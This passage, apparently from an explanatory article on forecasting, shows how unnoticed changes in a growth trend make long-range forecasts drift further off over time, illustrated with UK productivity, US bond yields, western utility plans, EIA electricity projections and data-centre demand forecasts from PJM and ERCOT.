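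When the percentage growth rate changes but the forecast keeps the old one, the error compounds from the date of the change, just as it would from the start if the rate had always been wrong. If growth falls from 5% to 2% a year when demand is 1,000, the ratio of forecast to actual demand rises by 2.9% every year. The forecast is 30 units too high after one year, 172 after five, 410 after ten and 1,167 after twenty.

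Forecasters cannot avoid these errors by studying past data more carefully, whatever method they use. Hendry and Doornik (1997), in *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure*, traced failures of this kind to events in the forecast period, which leave no trace in earlier data. Even methods designed to adapt quickly have no advantage in forecasting such events. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, studied a simple one, which assumes that the next period's growth will equal the latest growth. It recovers faster than a standard econometric model once a change is in the data, but its bias is no smaller when the change comes after the forecast is published.

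### A change shortly before the origin

In the running example, growth slowed two years before the origin, so a fifth of the ten-year sample reflects the new rate. When a forecaster fits a straight line to the whole sample, the new rate gets only about 10% of the weight in the estimated slope, half its share of the sample.

To see why, rescale time so that the sample runs from 0 to 1, and treat demand as a continuous curve y(x). The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, which is 1/12:

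slope = 12 ∫ (x − ½) y(x) dx.

Integrating by parts turns this into

slope = ∫ 6x(1 − x) y′(x) dx,

where y′(x) is the growth rate at date x. The fitted slope is therefore a weighted average of the growth rates at every date in the sample, with weights 6x(1 − x). The weight is 1.5 in the middle and zero at both ends. Growth in the middle of the sample raises half the readings relative to the other half, which tilts the line a lot. Growth just before the end affects only the last few readings.

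If a fraction L of the sample follows the change, the new growth rate gets the total weight of that last stretch:

weight = ∫ 6x(1 − x) dx, from 1 − L to 1, = L²(3 − 2L).

With L = 0.2, this is 0.04 × 2.6 = 0.104. The fitted growth rate is 50 − 0.104 × 30 = 46.9 units a year, while demand is growing by 20. Averaging the ten yearly changes would give the recent years a weight of 20% and produce the growth rate of 44 units a year mentioned earlier.

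The fitted line is also too high at the forecast origin. A least-squares line passes through the average of the data at the middle of the sample. Demand averaged 804 over the ten years, so at the origin, five years after the midpoint, the line is at 804 + 5 × 46.9 = 1,038. Actual demand is 1,000. The forecast therefore starts 38 units too high, and the error grows by 26.9 units a year, reaching 65 units (6% of actual demand) at one year, 119 (11%) at three and 173 (16%) at five.

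For any sample and horizon, with M the number of years since the change, the two parts combine into

error = δ(1 − L)² × [M + h(1 + 2L)].

The formula assumes continuous data, but real data come in separate readings, so the formula needs to be checked against them. The table shows lines fitted to the example without noise, first using 40 quarterly readings dated at the middle of each quarter, then using 11 yearly readings.

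| | Weight of new growth | Fitted growth | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10.4% | 46.9 | 65 | 119 | 173 |
| 40 quarterly readings | 10.4% | 46.9 | 65 | 119 | 173 |
| 11 yearly readings | 12.7% | 46.2 | 59 | 111 | 164 |

The formula is slightly off for the yearly readings because the last reading counts for more when there are only eleven, but the pattern is the same.

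Quarterly noise of 15 units gives the five-year forecast a standard deviation of about 17 units, a tenth of the bias. A good fit does not rule out this bias, because even with that noise the line accounts for about 98% of the variance in the ten years of readings.

The fitted line does even worse than a forecast that ignores the slowdown. Adding the old growth of 50 units a year to the latest level would give forecasts that are 30, 90 and 150 units too high at one, three and five years. The fitted growth rate is a little more accurate than 50, but the fitted line starts 38 units too high, and the better rate takes about twelve years to make up for that.

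More data reduce the error slowly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) point out in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that refitting a trend after the first reading past a break reduces the next error only slightly, by an amount that depends on the sample length. In the running example, the new growth rate has a weight of 3% after one year. The next table assumes that growth stays at 20 and that the forecaster keeps refitting the line to all the data, including the eight years of fast growth.

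| Years since the slowdown | Weight of new growth | Error five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 150 |
| 2 | 10% | 173 |
| 4 | 26% | 164 |
| 8 | 50% | 135 |
| 16 | 74% | 92 |

The five-year error grows at first, even as data from the slowdown accumulates, because demand moves away from the line faster than the line bends towards it. Eight years after the slowdown, the error is only 10% smaller than on the day growth changed, and every forecast made in those eight years is too high.

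### Outliers and level shifts near the end

A recent level shift can also tilt a fitted line. It amounts to a burst of growth or decline at a single date, so the same weights apply. A lasting fall of A units that starts when a fraction L of an N-year sample remains lowers the fitted slope by 6L(1 − L)A/N a year, even though the true growth rate hasn't changed.

Suppose demand grew by 50 units a year for ten years but ran 60 units below that trend in the final year. The fitted slope would be 6 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 60/10, or 3.2, units a year lower. Whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on what happens next.

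| Event | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low final year, then a return to the old path | −25 | −32 | −38 |
| Lasting fall of 60, one year before the origin | 35 | 28 | 22 |
| Lasting fall of 60, two years before the origin | 13 | 2 | −10 |
| Growth slows from 50 to 20, two years before the origin | 65 | 119 | 173 |

The forecasts in the top two rows are the same because the data up to the origin are the same. These forecasts are too low at every horizon if the bad year was an outlier, and too high for more than a decade if it was a level shift. A single low quarter at the end of the data causes a smaller error, making the five-year forecast about 10 units too low.

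When the level shift is two years old, the line starts above actual demand but its slope is too shallow, so the forecasts are too high at first and too low later. A level shift therefore gives a constant error only if the forecaster leaves the growth rate unchanged. An outlier also continues to distort the forecasts for a while after demand returns to normal. These distortions are still much smaller than those from the slowdown.

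### Why models return to an old trend

The economists David Hendry and Michael Clements developed a general explanation of why forecasts stay too high or too low for years. *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008) defines "forecast failure" as forecasts being significantly less accurate than the model's past fit or earlier record would suggest. Forecasts of a volatile series can be poor without failing in this sense, because nobody expected them to be accurate.

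Clements and Hendry sort the possible sources of forecast error by whether the errors they produce average zero. Estimating a model's coefficients from limited data, for example, mainly adds scatter, but unexpected shifts in the long-run averages and trends built into the model create a bias. More sophisticated estimation does not help with these shifts, because it only measures the old average or trend more precisely.

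Many economic models make such a bias persist because they assume a variable that has moved away from its long-run level or path will move back. Economists call these equilibrium-correction models. The assumption works well after a temporary disturbance, but after a lasting shift the model keeps predicting a return to the old level or path.

One example is a model in which demand closes a quarter of any gap from its long-run path each year. If demand settles 60 units below the old path, the model predicts normal growth plus a recovery of 15 units over the next year. The recovery doesn't happen, so the forecast is 15 units too high. A year later the gap is still 60, so the next one-year forecast is also 15 too high. The error is larger at longer horizons. A forecast for h years ahead is too high by 60 × (1 − 0.75^h), which is 15 at one year, 46 at five, and approaches 60 as h increases.

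A slope change has a worse effect because the gap between demand and the old path keeps widening. In the running example, demand at the origin is 1,000 and the old path is at 1,060. The model forecasts that this gap of 60 will shrink to 45 over the next year, when the old path reaches 1,110, so its demand forecast is 1,065. Demand would have to grow by 65 units, more than in any previous year, after two years of growing by 20. The forecasts are too high by 45, 125 and 196 units at one, three and five years. *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems* (Hendry, 2005) describes the same behaviour, in which forecasts tend to move in the opposite direction to the data after such a shift.

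These models used to be called "error-correction models", a name Clements and Hendry consider misleading because the models do not correct their errors when the equilibrium moves. The class is very large and includes ordinary regressions, most of the models that central banks use, and demand models with a fixed long-run relationship between electricity and income.

In a simulation in the same article, Clements and Hendry generated data from two variables that influence each other. They changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise but kept the long-run averages the same, and the data looked almost identical to the original. When they instead moved the long-run averages by only three standard deviations, the data changed drastically. A model can be badly wrong about how an economy works and still forecast well, provided it has the right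 averages and trends.

In the later paper, Clements and Hendry judge shifts in long-run averages to be the most damaging, and write that reasonable changes in the underlying growth rate rarely cause failure on the same scale. But there they analyze forecasts only one period ahead. In a ten-year forecast, a change in growth can easily do more damage than a level shift. A level shift of 60 units causes an error of 60 units at every horizon, while a fall of 30 units in yearly growth causes an error of 60 units after two years and 300 after ten.

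The account is persuasive about how the errors persist, but it doesn't explain why forecasters keep a model that has missed repeatedly. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) offers an explanation in which forecasters update their beliefs correctly but don't know which model generates the data, and features of the long run are hard to learn. In simulations, such forecasters produce biased forecasts with errors that persist from one period to the next, much like those in professional interest-rate forecasts and CBO's forecasts of economic growth. Learning could be slow in the running example because two years of weak growth are not strong evidence of a new trend to a forecaster who has seen many bad years followed by recoveries.

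The two explanations differ on whether forecasters are at fault, although the error is the same size for the user of the forecast either way. If Farmer and colleagues are right, sensible forecasters can still make a run of errors in the same direction, and the bias may be obvious only in hindsight.

### UK productivity

British forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked, are a well-known example. Productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The OBR went on using the pre-2008 growth rate long afterwards, according to *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, an Economics Observatory article by Jennifer Castle and Hendry. The OBR publishes new five-year forecasts twice a year. In Castle and Hendry's chart of these forecasts, each one rises steeply from a nearly flat line of actual values, like the spines on a hedgehog.

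Starting each forecast from the latest data did not remove the bias, because the error was in the growth rate. The slowdown was also harder to see at the time than it is on a graph today. Early output figures are incomplete, and statisticians fill the gaps using rules based on past behaviour, which can hide a change for a while.

Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, extended the comparison to 2025. They compared the OBR's forecasts with those from a method that takes its growth rate from the previous two years. Over the whole period, the two were about equally accurate up to ten quarters ahead. Beyond that, the OBR's errors were larger, and the difference grew with the horizon. An outdated growth rate would produce this pattern, because its effect starts small and accumulates.

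Castle and colleagues were recommending their own method to a parliamentary committee, and they had developed it knowing about the productivity slowdown. It is easier to find a method that would have worked than to choose one in advance. They report a similar pattern in forecasts made since late 2022, after they had published the method. This is a fairer test, but it covers only about three years. These limitations don't affect the evidence on the direction of the OBR's errors, because productivity was repeatedly lower than it forecast.

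### US bond yields

The yield on ten-year US government bonds, roughly the interest rate at which the government borrows for ten years, fell for about four decades from the early 1980s. Forecasters repeatedly overestimated it. CBO (2023) reports that its forecasts were too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points over the first two years and 0.9 over the first five. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, was too high by 0.5 and 1.0 points.

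These figures are roughly consistent with an error that grows in a straight line from the date of publication. CBO averages each forecast over the whole two-year or five-year period, so the average of such an error would be 2.5 times as large over five years as over two. The reported ratio is about 2.3, and rounding could easily account for the difference. The implied bias grows by a little under 0.4 points for each year ahead.

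Bias also makes up more of the total error at the longer horizon. CBO's root mean squared error was 0.8 points over two years and 1.2 points over five, so the squared bias was about a quarter of the mean squared error at two years and more than half at five. The running example shows the same pattern more strongly because it contains no other shocks.

CBO attributes part of the decline to lower inflation. Other possible causes it lists include an ageing population, slower economic growth and higher saving in emerging economies. Forecasters underestimated how strong and lasting these influences would be. Because they all faced the same decline, their errors aren't independent evidence of a bias. The decline has since ended, with the yield averaging 4.0% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024 after staying below 3% for most of the 2010s, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to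 2028*.

### Whether changes up and down cancel out

One objection is that growth both speeds up and slows down, so the errors should cancel over a long record, as they did in the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts.

CBO's forecasts of economic growth support this objection. American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974, about 1.5% a year from then until the mid-1990s, more than 3% a year for nearly a decade from 1997, and 1.4% a year from 2006. Forecasts of output growth were too high in the late 1970s, too low in the late 1990s, and mostly too high again after 2000, with recessions adding to the errors. But since about 1980, the average error in CBO's growth forecasts has been within 0.05 percentage points of zero over two years and within 0.2 points over five. Although those averages leave out most of the overestimates of the 1970s, there is clearly no large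 bias across the whole record.

The same record contains long periods of one-sided error. A forecaster who continued to expect 2.8% productivity growth after it had fallen to 1.5% would have overestimated the level of productivity by about 7% after five years and 14% after ten. Growth did not accelerate until 1997, more than twenty years after it fell, which was too late to help anyone who relied on such a forecast.

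The errors also need many changes of trend to cancel, and most records contain only a few. Suppose the five-year error is 150 units in every episode, with either sign equally likely. Over very many episodes, the mean error is zero and the standard deviation is 150 units. With three episodes of equal length, the errors cannot fully cancel, so the mean is at least 50 units above or below zero. A bias in a record this short may therefore be no help in predicting the next change.

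The changes must also balance. Suppose slowdowns of δ units a year happen at a rate r per year and accelerations of the same size at a rate s, and the forecaster always knows the current growth rate at the origin. Each later change contributes δ(h − c) to the error, so adding up over all possible dates gives

average error = (r − s) × δh²/2.

With six slowdowns and four accelerations a century and δ = 30, the forecasts are too high on average by 7.5 units at five years and 30 at ten. In an industry approaching saturation, where most customers already have the product, slowdowns could outnumber accelerations by more. The average bias grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer forecast is more likely to include a change in trend and leaves more time for the resulting error to grow. The average bias is still far smaller than the error within a single episode.

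Because growth compounds, errors from balanced changes in the growth rate may not cancel on every measure. Suppose a forecaster expects 3% annual growth from a level of 1,000, and actual growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After twenty years, the forecast is 131 units too low on average, but 8% too high on average when each error is calculated as a percentage of actual demand. Anyone who reports that the errors cancel needs to specify the measure.

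### Building capacity once

The average bias over many episodes is useful for judging a forecasting office, or for a company whose many small investments depend on unrelated trends. But someone who builds one large plant needs to know the bias within the present episode.

In the running example, a company that sizes a plant for the fitted line's five-year forecast will build for 1,273 units, but actual demand will be 1,100. At 20 units of growth a year, demand will take almost nine more years to fill the spare 173 units of capacity. If the company's previous forecast was 173 units too low, the two errors average zero, but the company has paid for both a shortage and unused capacity.

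The company can't know the direction of a change in trend that hasn't happened yet. If slowdowns and accelerations are equally likely, such changes are a reason to plan for a wider range of demand without moving its centre. But if the trend changed two years before the forecast origin, the direction of the change is already in the data, and the company can reduce the bias if it recognises the change before it commits to a size.

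Building in stages limits the damage because the company can base each stage on a newer forecast, but this would not help much if the new forecasts came from the same fitted line. Eight years after the slowdown, that line's forecast for five years ahead is still 135 units too high.

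## Two changes of trend in US electricity demand

The trend in US electricity demand has changed twice in about twenty years. Sales grew by 2.0% a year from 1993 to 2007 and by less than 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2021, according to figures in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective*. Growth then resumed. In its 2026 outlook, EIA estimates that electricity consumption grew by 2.1% a year over the previous five years. Enough time has passed since the slowdown to show how forecast errors grew for more than a decade after it, but most of the long-range forecasts affected by the upturn have not reached their target dates.

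### Twelve western utilities

Many American utilities publish integrated resource plans, which forecast demand up to twenty years ahead and set out how the company will meet it. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2016) compared plans that twelve western utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand up to 2014. These were the largest utilities in the region, excluding three Californian companies that plan under different rules, and they served about a third of the region's customers.

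Carvallo and colleagues took the central forecast from each plan and subtracted any expected savings from efficiency programmes that the utility had not already deducted. They calculated the total error by dividing the sum of the signed yearly errors by total actual demand over the same years. They also calculated the growth error, which is the difference between forecast and actual average growth from the first forecast year to 2014.

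| Utility | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 2.2% | −1.4% | 7% |
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Sierra Pacific Power | 1.4% | −0.9% | 12% |
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 1.8% | −0.4% | 6% |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Puget Sound Energy | 1.7% | −0.2% | 1% |
| Avista | 1.7% | −0.1% | 17% |
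| Idaho Power | 1.4% | −0.1% | 10% |
| Seattle City Light | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6% |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6% | 1.2% | −2% |

Eleven of the twelve overestimated growth. Forecast growth averaged 1.6% a year, while actual growth averaged almost exactly zero. Across all the utilities and years, forecast demand was 7.5% above actual demand.

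The total error could be small even when the forecast growth rate was wrong. Puget Sound Energy predicted that demand would grow by 1.7% a year, but it shrank slightly. The total error was still only 1%, so the forecast must have been too low in some years and too high in others, and these errors nearly cancelled.

The count of eleven is less certain because of PacifiCorp. When Carvallo and colleagues compare successive plans, they give different growth rates for some of the same forecasts. In the table above, PacifiCorp's first plan is too high, with forecast growth of 1.9% against actual growth of 1.3%. In the later comparison it is too low, at 1.12% against 1.47%. The overall pattern does not depend on PacifiCorp, but small differences between utilities may not mean much.

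Forecasts of peak demand were also too high in eight of the eleven cases that Carvallo and colleagues could check. But peaks generally grew faster than energy use. In Los Angeles, the peak grew by 1.8% a year against a forecast of 0.3%, although the utility had overestimated growth in energy use. A utility builds plants largely to meet the peak, so a slowdown in energy sales does not always reduce the capacity it needs.

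### Forecasts made after the slowdown

Utilities revise these plans every few years and can correct the growth rate each time. Avista, which serves parts of Washington and Idaho, lowered its forecast after the 2008 recession, but actual growth fell too.

| First year of Avista's forecast | Forecast growth to 2014 | Actual growth to 2014 | Growth error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.35% | −0.07% | 2.4 |
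| 2007 | 2.60% | −0.38% | 3.0 |
| 2009 | 1.78% | −0.41% | 2.2 |
| 2011 | 1.62% | −1.11% | 2.7 |

Carvallo and colleagues conclude that the utilities lowered their forecasts over time but still overestimated demand. But of the eleven utilities with more than one plan, only five forecast slower growth in the latest plan than in the first. The other six forecast faster growth, including Portland General Electric, whose growth forecast rose from 1.8% to 2.1% and then to 2.3%. All eleven of the latest forecasts were above actual growth.

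A utility can lower its forecast for every future year and still forecast faster growth, because the new forecast starts from a lower level. The result resembles the OBR's productivity forecasts.

Some of the later comparisons cover only two years, so they are a poor guide to the size of the error. Carvallo and colleagues did not adjust actual demand for weather, and one unusual year can dominate such a short period. In New Mexico, for example, measured demand fell by 4.6% a year from 2012 to 2014, which is unlikely to be the long-run trend.

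### Waiting for the economy to recover

Most of the utilities expected the economy to recover quickly after 2008, as it had after earlier recessions, and electricity demand to recover with it. In both its 2009 and 2011 plans, Avista expected the recession to end by 2011. It did not report until 2015 that population and employment growth in its area had begun to recover. Idaho Power lowered its forecast of growth in the number of households from 1.7% a year in 2006 to 1.3% in 2009 and 1.2% in 2011, but still expected some recovery.

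These forecasts resemble those of the equilibrium-correction models in the previous section, which keep predicting a return to an old path. The utilities had reason to expect a return, because fast recoveries had been normal. But after several years of weak demand, they were still treating a change in trend as a temporary disturbance.

By the later plans, seven of the twelve utilities also used economic forecasts from the same company, IHS Global Insight. An anonymous utility planner told Carvallo and colleagues that forecasts from an unnamed outside provider had consistently overstated the speed and strength of the local recovery. The planner suggested that utilities kept using such forecasts partly because regulators trusted them more than the utilities' own. Because so many of the utilities shared an economic forecast, the eleven overestimates are much weaker evidence than eleven separate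 mistakes would be.

*Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), a later journal article on the same twelve utilities, identifies overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from the utilities' own explanations. No plan contained enough detail for the researchers to rerun the forecast with actual economic growth. In 2016, the researchers had listed the role of underestimated efficiency gains as an open question.

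More complex forecasting models had somewhat smaller errors, though the relationship was weak. Utilities that sold more of their power to industry tended to have larger errors. Actual growth was below even the low scenario at seven of the nine utilities that published high and low scenarios for energy.

### Capacity that followed the forecast

The utilities kept adding capacity after demand stopped growing. Carvallo and colleagues compared new capacity with peak demand, counting only the output likely to be available at the peak, such as 85% of a coal plant's rated capacity and 10% of a wind farm's. Together, the utilities planned to add about 12 gigawatts by 2014 to serve forecast peak growth of about 9 gigawatts, and they acquired about 11 gigawatts. From 2007 to 2014 alone, they added more than 8 gigawatts, while their combined peak grew by less than 1 gigawatt.

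Replacing old plants accounts for part of the difference. The utilities retired about 2.5 gigawatts between 2005 and 2014, roughly a third of the excess. Some of the rest may be due to renewable-energy mandates, or to utilities' caution in case demand rebounded faster than they could build plants.

Carvallo and colleagues infer that forecast accuracy may matter less for these purchases than people believe, because purchases did not follow demand. The same figures could also mean that the forecasts drove the purchases, since the utilities bought nearly as much as they had originally planned and those plans rested on the forecasts. If so, the forecast errors led to spare capacity that customers may have had to pay for. Totals for twelve companies cannot show which explanation is right, especially as three of the companies account for over 80% of the retirements. The totals do show that revising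 a forecast is not enough to prevent overbuilding if the company does not also revise what it buys.

### Federal projections by horizon

EIA has published long-term projections every year since well before the slowdown, so its record shows more clearly how the error depends on the horizon. Its 2022 retrospective lists the percentage error in electricity sales for each edition and projected year. The table averages these errors, keeping their signs, by the number of years after the first projected year in each edition.

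| Editions | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | −2% | −3% | −3% | +2% |
| 2001–2008 | +1% | +6% | +14% | +23% |
| 2009–2021 | −1% | +3% | +6% | – |
| All editions | −1% | +2% | +6% | +12% |
| Standard deviation, all editions | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% |

The actual figures end in 2021, so fewer of the later editions can be checked at the longer horizons. The ten-year average for 2009–2021, for example, comes from only four editions.

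Averaged over all editions, the projections are slightly too low one year ahead and 12% too high fifteen years ahead. The squared bias makes up about a tenth of the mean squared error at one year and half at fifteen. Most of this bias comes from the 2001 to 2008 editions, because they came out when demand was still growing or had only just stopped.

Projections in the 1990s editions were too low at first because EIA underestimated growth in demand. When growth stopped, the projections kept rising and eventually exceeded actual demand. The 1996 edition, for example, was 8% too low for 2007 and 4% too high for 2015. The average error at fifteen years is small for this group because errors in opposite directions, caused by two different misjudgements of growth, offset each other.

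The errors started growing when demand stopped growing, regardless of the projection's age, as expected after a change in slope. Projections in the 1998, 2000 and 2006 editions all stayed within about 3% of actual sales up to 2008. By 2020 they were too high by 16%, 17% and 24.5%, respectively.

The error in the 2006 edition's forecasts grew almost in a straight line, as the previous section described. The forecasts were 0.1% too high for 2007, 8% for 2011, 15% for 2015 and 22% for 2019. EIA had projected growth of about 1.6% a year after 2007, but actual growth was almost zero.

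The agency lowered the growth rate it projected. The 2005 edition projected 2.1% a year over its first ten years, the 2008 edition 1.0% and the 2012 edition 0.5%. The 2014 edition then raised the rate to 1.1% for the eight years to 2021, although sales had barely changed since 2007. Its projection for 2021 was 6% too high, compared with 4% for the 2012 edition.

In 2014, the record of EIA's electricity sales projections showed little sign of bias. In the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014*, 53.8% of the projections were too high, and the average absolute error was 4.9%. By the 2022 edition, the figures had risen to 70.5% and 7.4%. In the 2014 count, early underestimates had balanced later overestimates, even though demand had already been flat for about seven years. EIA cautions that such counts don't establish bias without formal statistical tests.

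These records are good evidence of how a slope change produces errors, because many forecasts with different origins went wrong at about the same date. They are much weaker evidence that demand forecasters are habitually optimistic, because the utilities and EIA faced the same national slowdown, and the 1990s editions were mostly too low for their first ten years. We also cannot tell from one country's demand how often such slowdowns occur, or whether forecasters elsewhere would have responded sooner.

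### Recession, pandemic and new laws

EIA's energy projections leave out new laws by design, and its March 2026 retrospective does not separate the error this causes from error with other causes. The new laws and rules EIA names include stricter standards for appliances and vehicles, new building codes and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Modellers could in principle have found some of the shift towards less energy-intensive activities in past data, because it was gradual and was not a change in the law.

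The financial crisis and the pandemic by themselves explain little of the lasting change in the growth of electricity sales. Sales fell by 3.7% in 2009 but were slightly above their 2008 level by 2010. They fell by 0.9% in 2020 and passed their 2019 level the next year. Both falls look like outliers, yet the 2006 edition's forecast for 2021 was 23.5% too high. Anyone who looked only for a recovery from the recession would have found one in 2010 and might have missed the change in growth.

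Slower economic growth after the recession explains much more. The 2006 edition assumed the economy would grow by an average of 3.1% a year through 2021, but actual growth averaged 1.8%. It also projected that electricity sales would grow about half as fast as the economy. If the same ratio applied to the shortfall, slower economic growth would account for about 0.6 percentage points of the 1.3-point error in yearly electricity growth.

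The remaining half would come from the economy using less electricity per unit of output than EIA expected. This half includes the effects of new efficiency standards, cheaper efficient equipment and the move away from heavy industry. The calculation is rough, because the model's response to slower growth may differ from the average ratio, but it suggests that the assumption of unchanged laws caused less than half of the error in this edition.

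EIA buys its economic projections from an outside company, as many of the utilities did. In the 2022 retrospective, it names economic activity and oil prices, both inputs to its model, as two of the main sources of error. A better model of electricity use would therefore have corrected only part of the error.

### Growth returns

American power plants generated a record amount of electricity in 2025, 2.8% more than in 2024 (Peterson, 2026, *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*). Data centres account for only part of the upturn. Sales to commercial customers, which include data centres, rose by 2.9%, but sales to households and industry also rose, by 2.2% and 0.7% respectively.

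EIA's figure of 2.1% a year somewhat overstates the change in trend because it starts from 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand. If total consumption fell in 2020 by the same percentage as sales, growth from 2019 to 2025 was about 1.6% a year, still far above the rate in the flat years.

EIA's 2015 to 2020 editions, made before the upturn, were all too high for 2021, by between 0.3% and 4.3%. Only the 2021 edition was too low, by 3.0% at a horizon of one year. It had projected a weak recovery from the pandemic.

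The errors for 2025 can be estimated roughly. Sales in 2020 were 3,718 billion kilowatt-hours, and growth of 2.1% a year would bring them to about 4,125 billion in 2025. The 2017 edition projected growth of 0.5% a year from 2016 to 2021. If that rate continued, its figure for 2025 would be about 3,900 billion, or 5.5% too low at a horizon of nine years. The 2015 edition projected growth of 0.8% a year, which would make its figure only about 1% too low. These figures extend EIA's growth rates and may differ from its published projections.

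The 2015 edition would do better in 2025 partly because its overestimate during the flat years offset some of the later growth that it did not project. An analyst who checked only the 2025 figure would mistake these offsetting errors for a correct forecast of the upturn. The forecasts of the mid-2000s would still be far too high. The 2006 edition projected 4,688 billion kilowatt-hours for 2021, well above even the estimated sales for 2025.

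### How far data-centre forecasts have moved

Data centres have made the outlook much harder to agree on. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, raised its forecast of US data-centre demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 gigawatts, an increase of 83%. Such a large revision for the same year shows how uncertain these forecasts are, but it is too early to tell whether the old forecast was too low or the new one is too high.

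EIA's range for total demand is much narrower. Its 2026 outlook projects that electricity consumption will grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, depending on the case. Even the highest rate is below the 2.1% of the past five years. If growth continued at 2.1%, consumption would rise by 68% over 25 years, compared with 25% to 50% in EIA's projections.

In EIA's case with rapid growth in servers for artificial intelligence, data-centre servers use 818 billion kilowatt-hours in 2050, 84% more than in the central case. This is equivalent to a constant load of about 93 gigawatts, which is not directly comparable with BloombergNEF's figure because it excludes cooling and is an average over the year. Across EIA's cases, data-centre servers and electric vehicles together account for 50% to 80% of the growth in demand by 2050, but only 10% to 25% of total demand. A large error in the data-centre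 forecast would therefore affect the growth rate of demand much more than its level.

Not all recent revisions have been upward. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its territory includes the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia. PJM's *2026 load report* forecasts lower demand for every year through 2032 than its 2025 forecast did. PJM attributes the reduction to new figures for electric vehicles, the economy and very large customers.

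### Whether current forecasts are too high

Critics argue that many planned data centres will never be built. An article in the trade publication RTO Insider says utilities may never supply power to most of the projects now requesting a connection. It argues that forecasts of data-centre demand have probably added billions of dollars in unnecessary costs through PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future years. The R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* suggests that PJM check utilities' figures for large customers more closely. It also predicts that the updated forecasts will lead state officials to reconsider utilities' requests to own power plants again.

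Carvallo and colleagues noted that industrial customers commonly told the western utilities when they planned to open or expand, but rarely when they planned to close or shrink. A forecast that adds up customers' announcements will tend to be too high for this reason alone. A developer that applies for power in several places before choosing one would add to the error.

Early results from PJM do not show such a bias at short range. PJM (2026) compared the large loads in its 2025 forecast with the actual large loads at the July 2025 peak. PJM adds these loads, mostly data centres, to its ordinary forecast using figures from local utilities. Four zones had both forecast and actual figures.

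| Zone | Forecast, megawatts | Actual, megawatts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | −11% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | +2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (Illinois) | 546 | 623 | −12% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | +13% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | −7% |

The forecast was 7% too low overall, but it was made in the same year as its target date. A data centre that will draw power within months already has a building and a grid connection, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether developers will complete their plans for 2030.

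PJM also expects large load to become less concentrated in Virginia. The Dominion zone had 68% of measured large load in July 2025, but the 2026 forecast puts its share at 36% by 2030. Much of the expected growth is in zones for which PJM has published no actual data-centre demand. Forecasts for those zones may be less accurate than forecasts for Virginia, even if the Virginia forecasts have been good.

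The comparison leaves several questions open. In *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*, Sussler (2026), writing for Maryland's advocate for utility customers, asked PJM whether it had adjusted the figures for weather, whether all utilities measured large loads in the same way, and how much customers use of the capacity they have reserved. He had earlier asked for a record of delayed and cancelled projects. Without that record, the first year's error doesn't distinguish a data centre that never opens, which causes a lasting shortfall, from one that opens two years late, which causes a temporary one.

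The gap between forecast and present demand is much wider in Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, filed a preliminary forecast in April 2026 that peak demand would reach about 368 gigawatts in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026). The record at the time was 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023. Peak demand would have to grow by more than 23% a year for seven years to rise from its 2025 level to the 2032 forecast.

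ERCOT compiled these figures from utilities' submissions under new state rules, and told regulators that it had "concerns" about using them to plan the grid, as Texas Scorecard reports. In May, ERCOT (2026) proposed reducing the forecast, with one option based on how many earlier projects had started drawing power. By September, Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) was citing an ERCOT forecast of 154 gigawatts for 2035, less than half the preliminary figure for 2032.

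The list of applicants is a reason for caution. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) listed 321 gigawatts of applications for which developers had not yet submitted any studies, and another 94 gigawatts under review. Only 5.9 gigawatts of large loads were already drawing power, and a further 3.2 gigawatts had approval to start.

Demand in Texas has grown, but much more slowly than the preliminary forecast would require. The peak in August 2025 was 83.9 gigawatts, below the 2023 record. Texas RE, which oversees the grid's reliability, reported that this was about 3% above ERCOT's central estimate in that month's outlook. That outlook extended only weeks ahead, so the error reflects weather and daily operations more than the long-term trend. In the highest week that Ascend Analytics reports for summer 2026, average demand was 6% above the 2023 record. EIA linked the high demand to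 sustained heat, so some of this increase may not last.

Short-range forecasts can therefore be too low while long-range forecasts are too high. The short-range forecasts in Texas and Virginia mostly concern customers who are already connected, some of whom used more power than expected. The forecasts for the 2030s depend on projects that may be late, smaller than planned or never built. Judging today's long-range forecasts will require following the same projects for several years, including the ones that developers abandon.

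## Finding trend changes in past data

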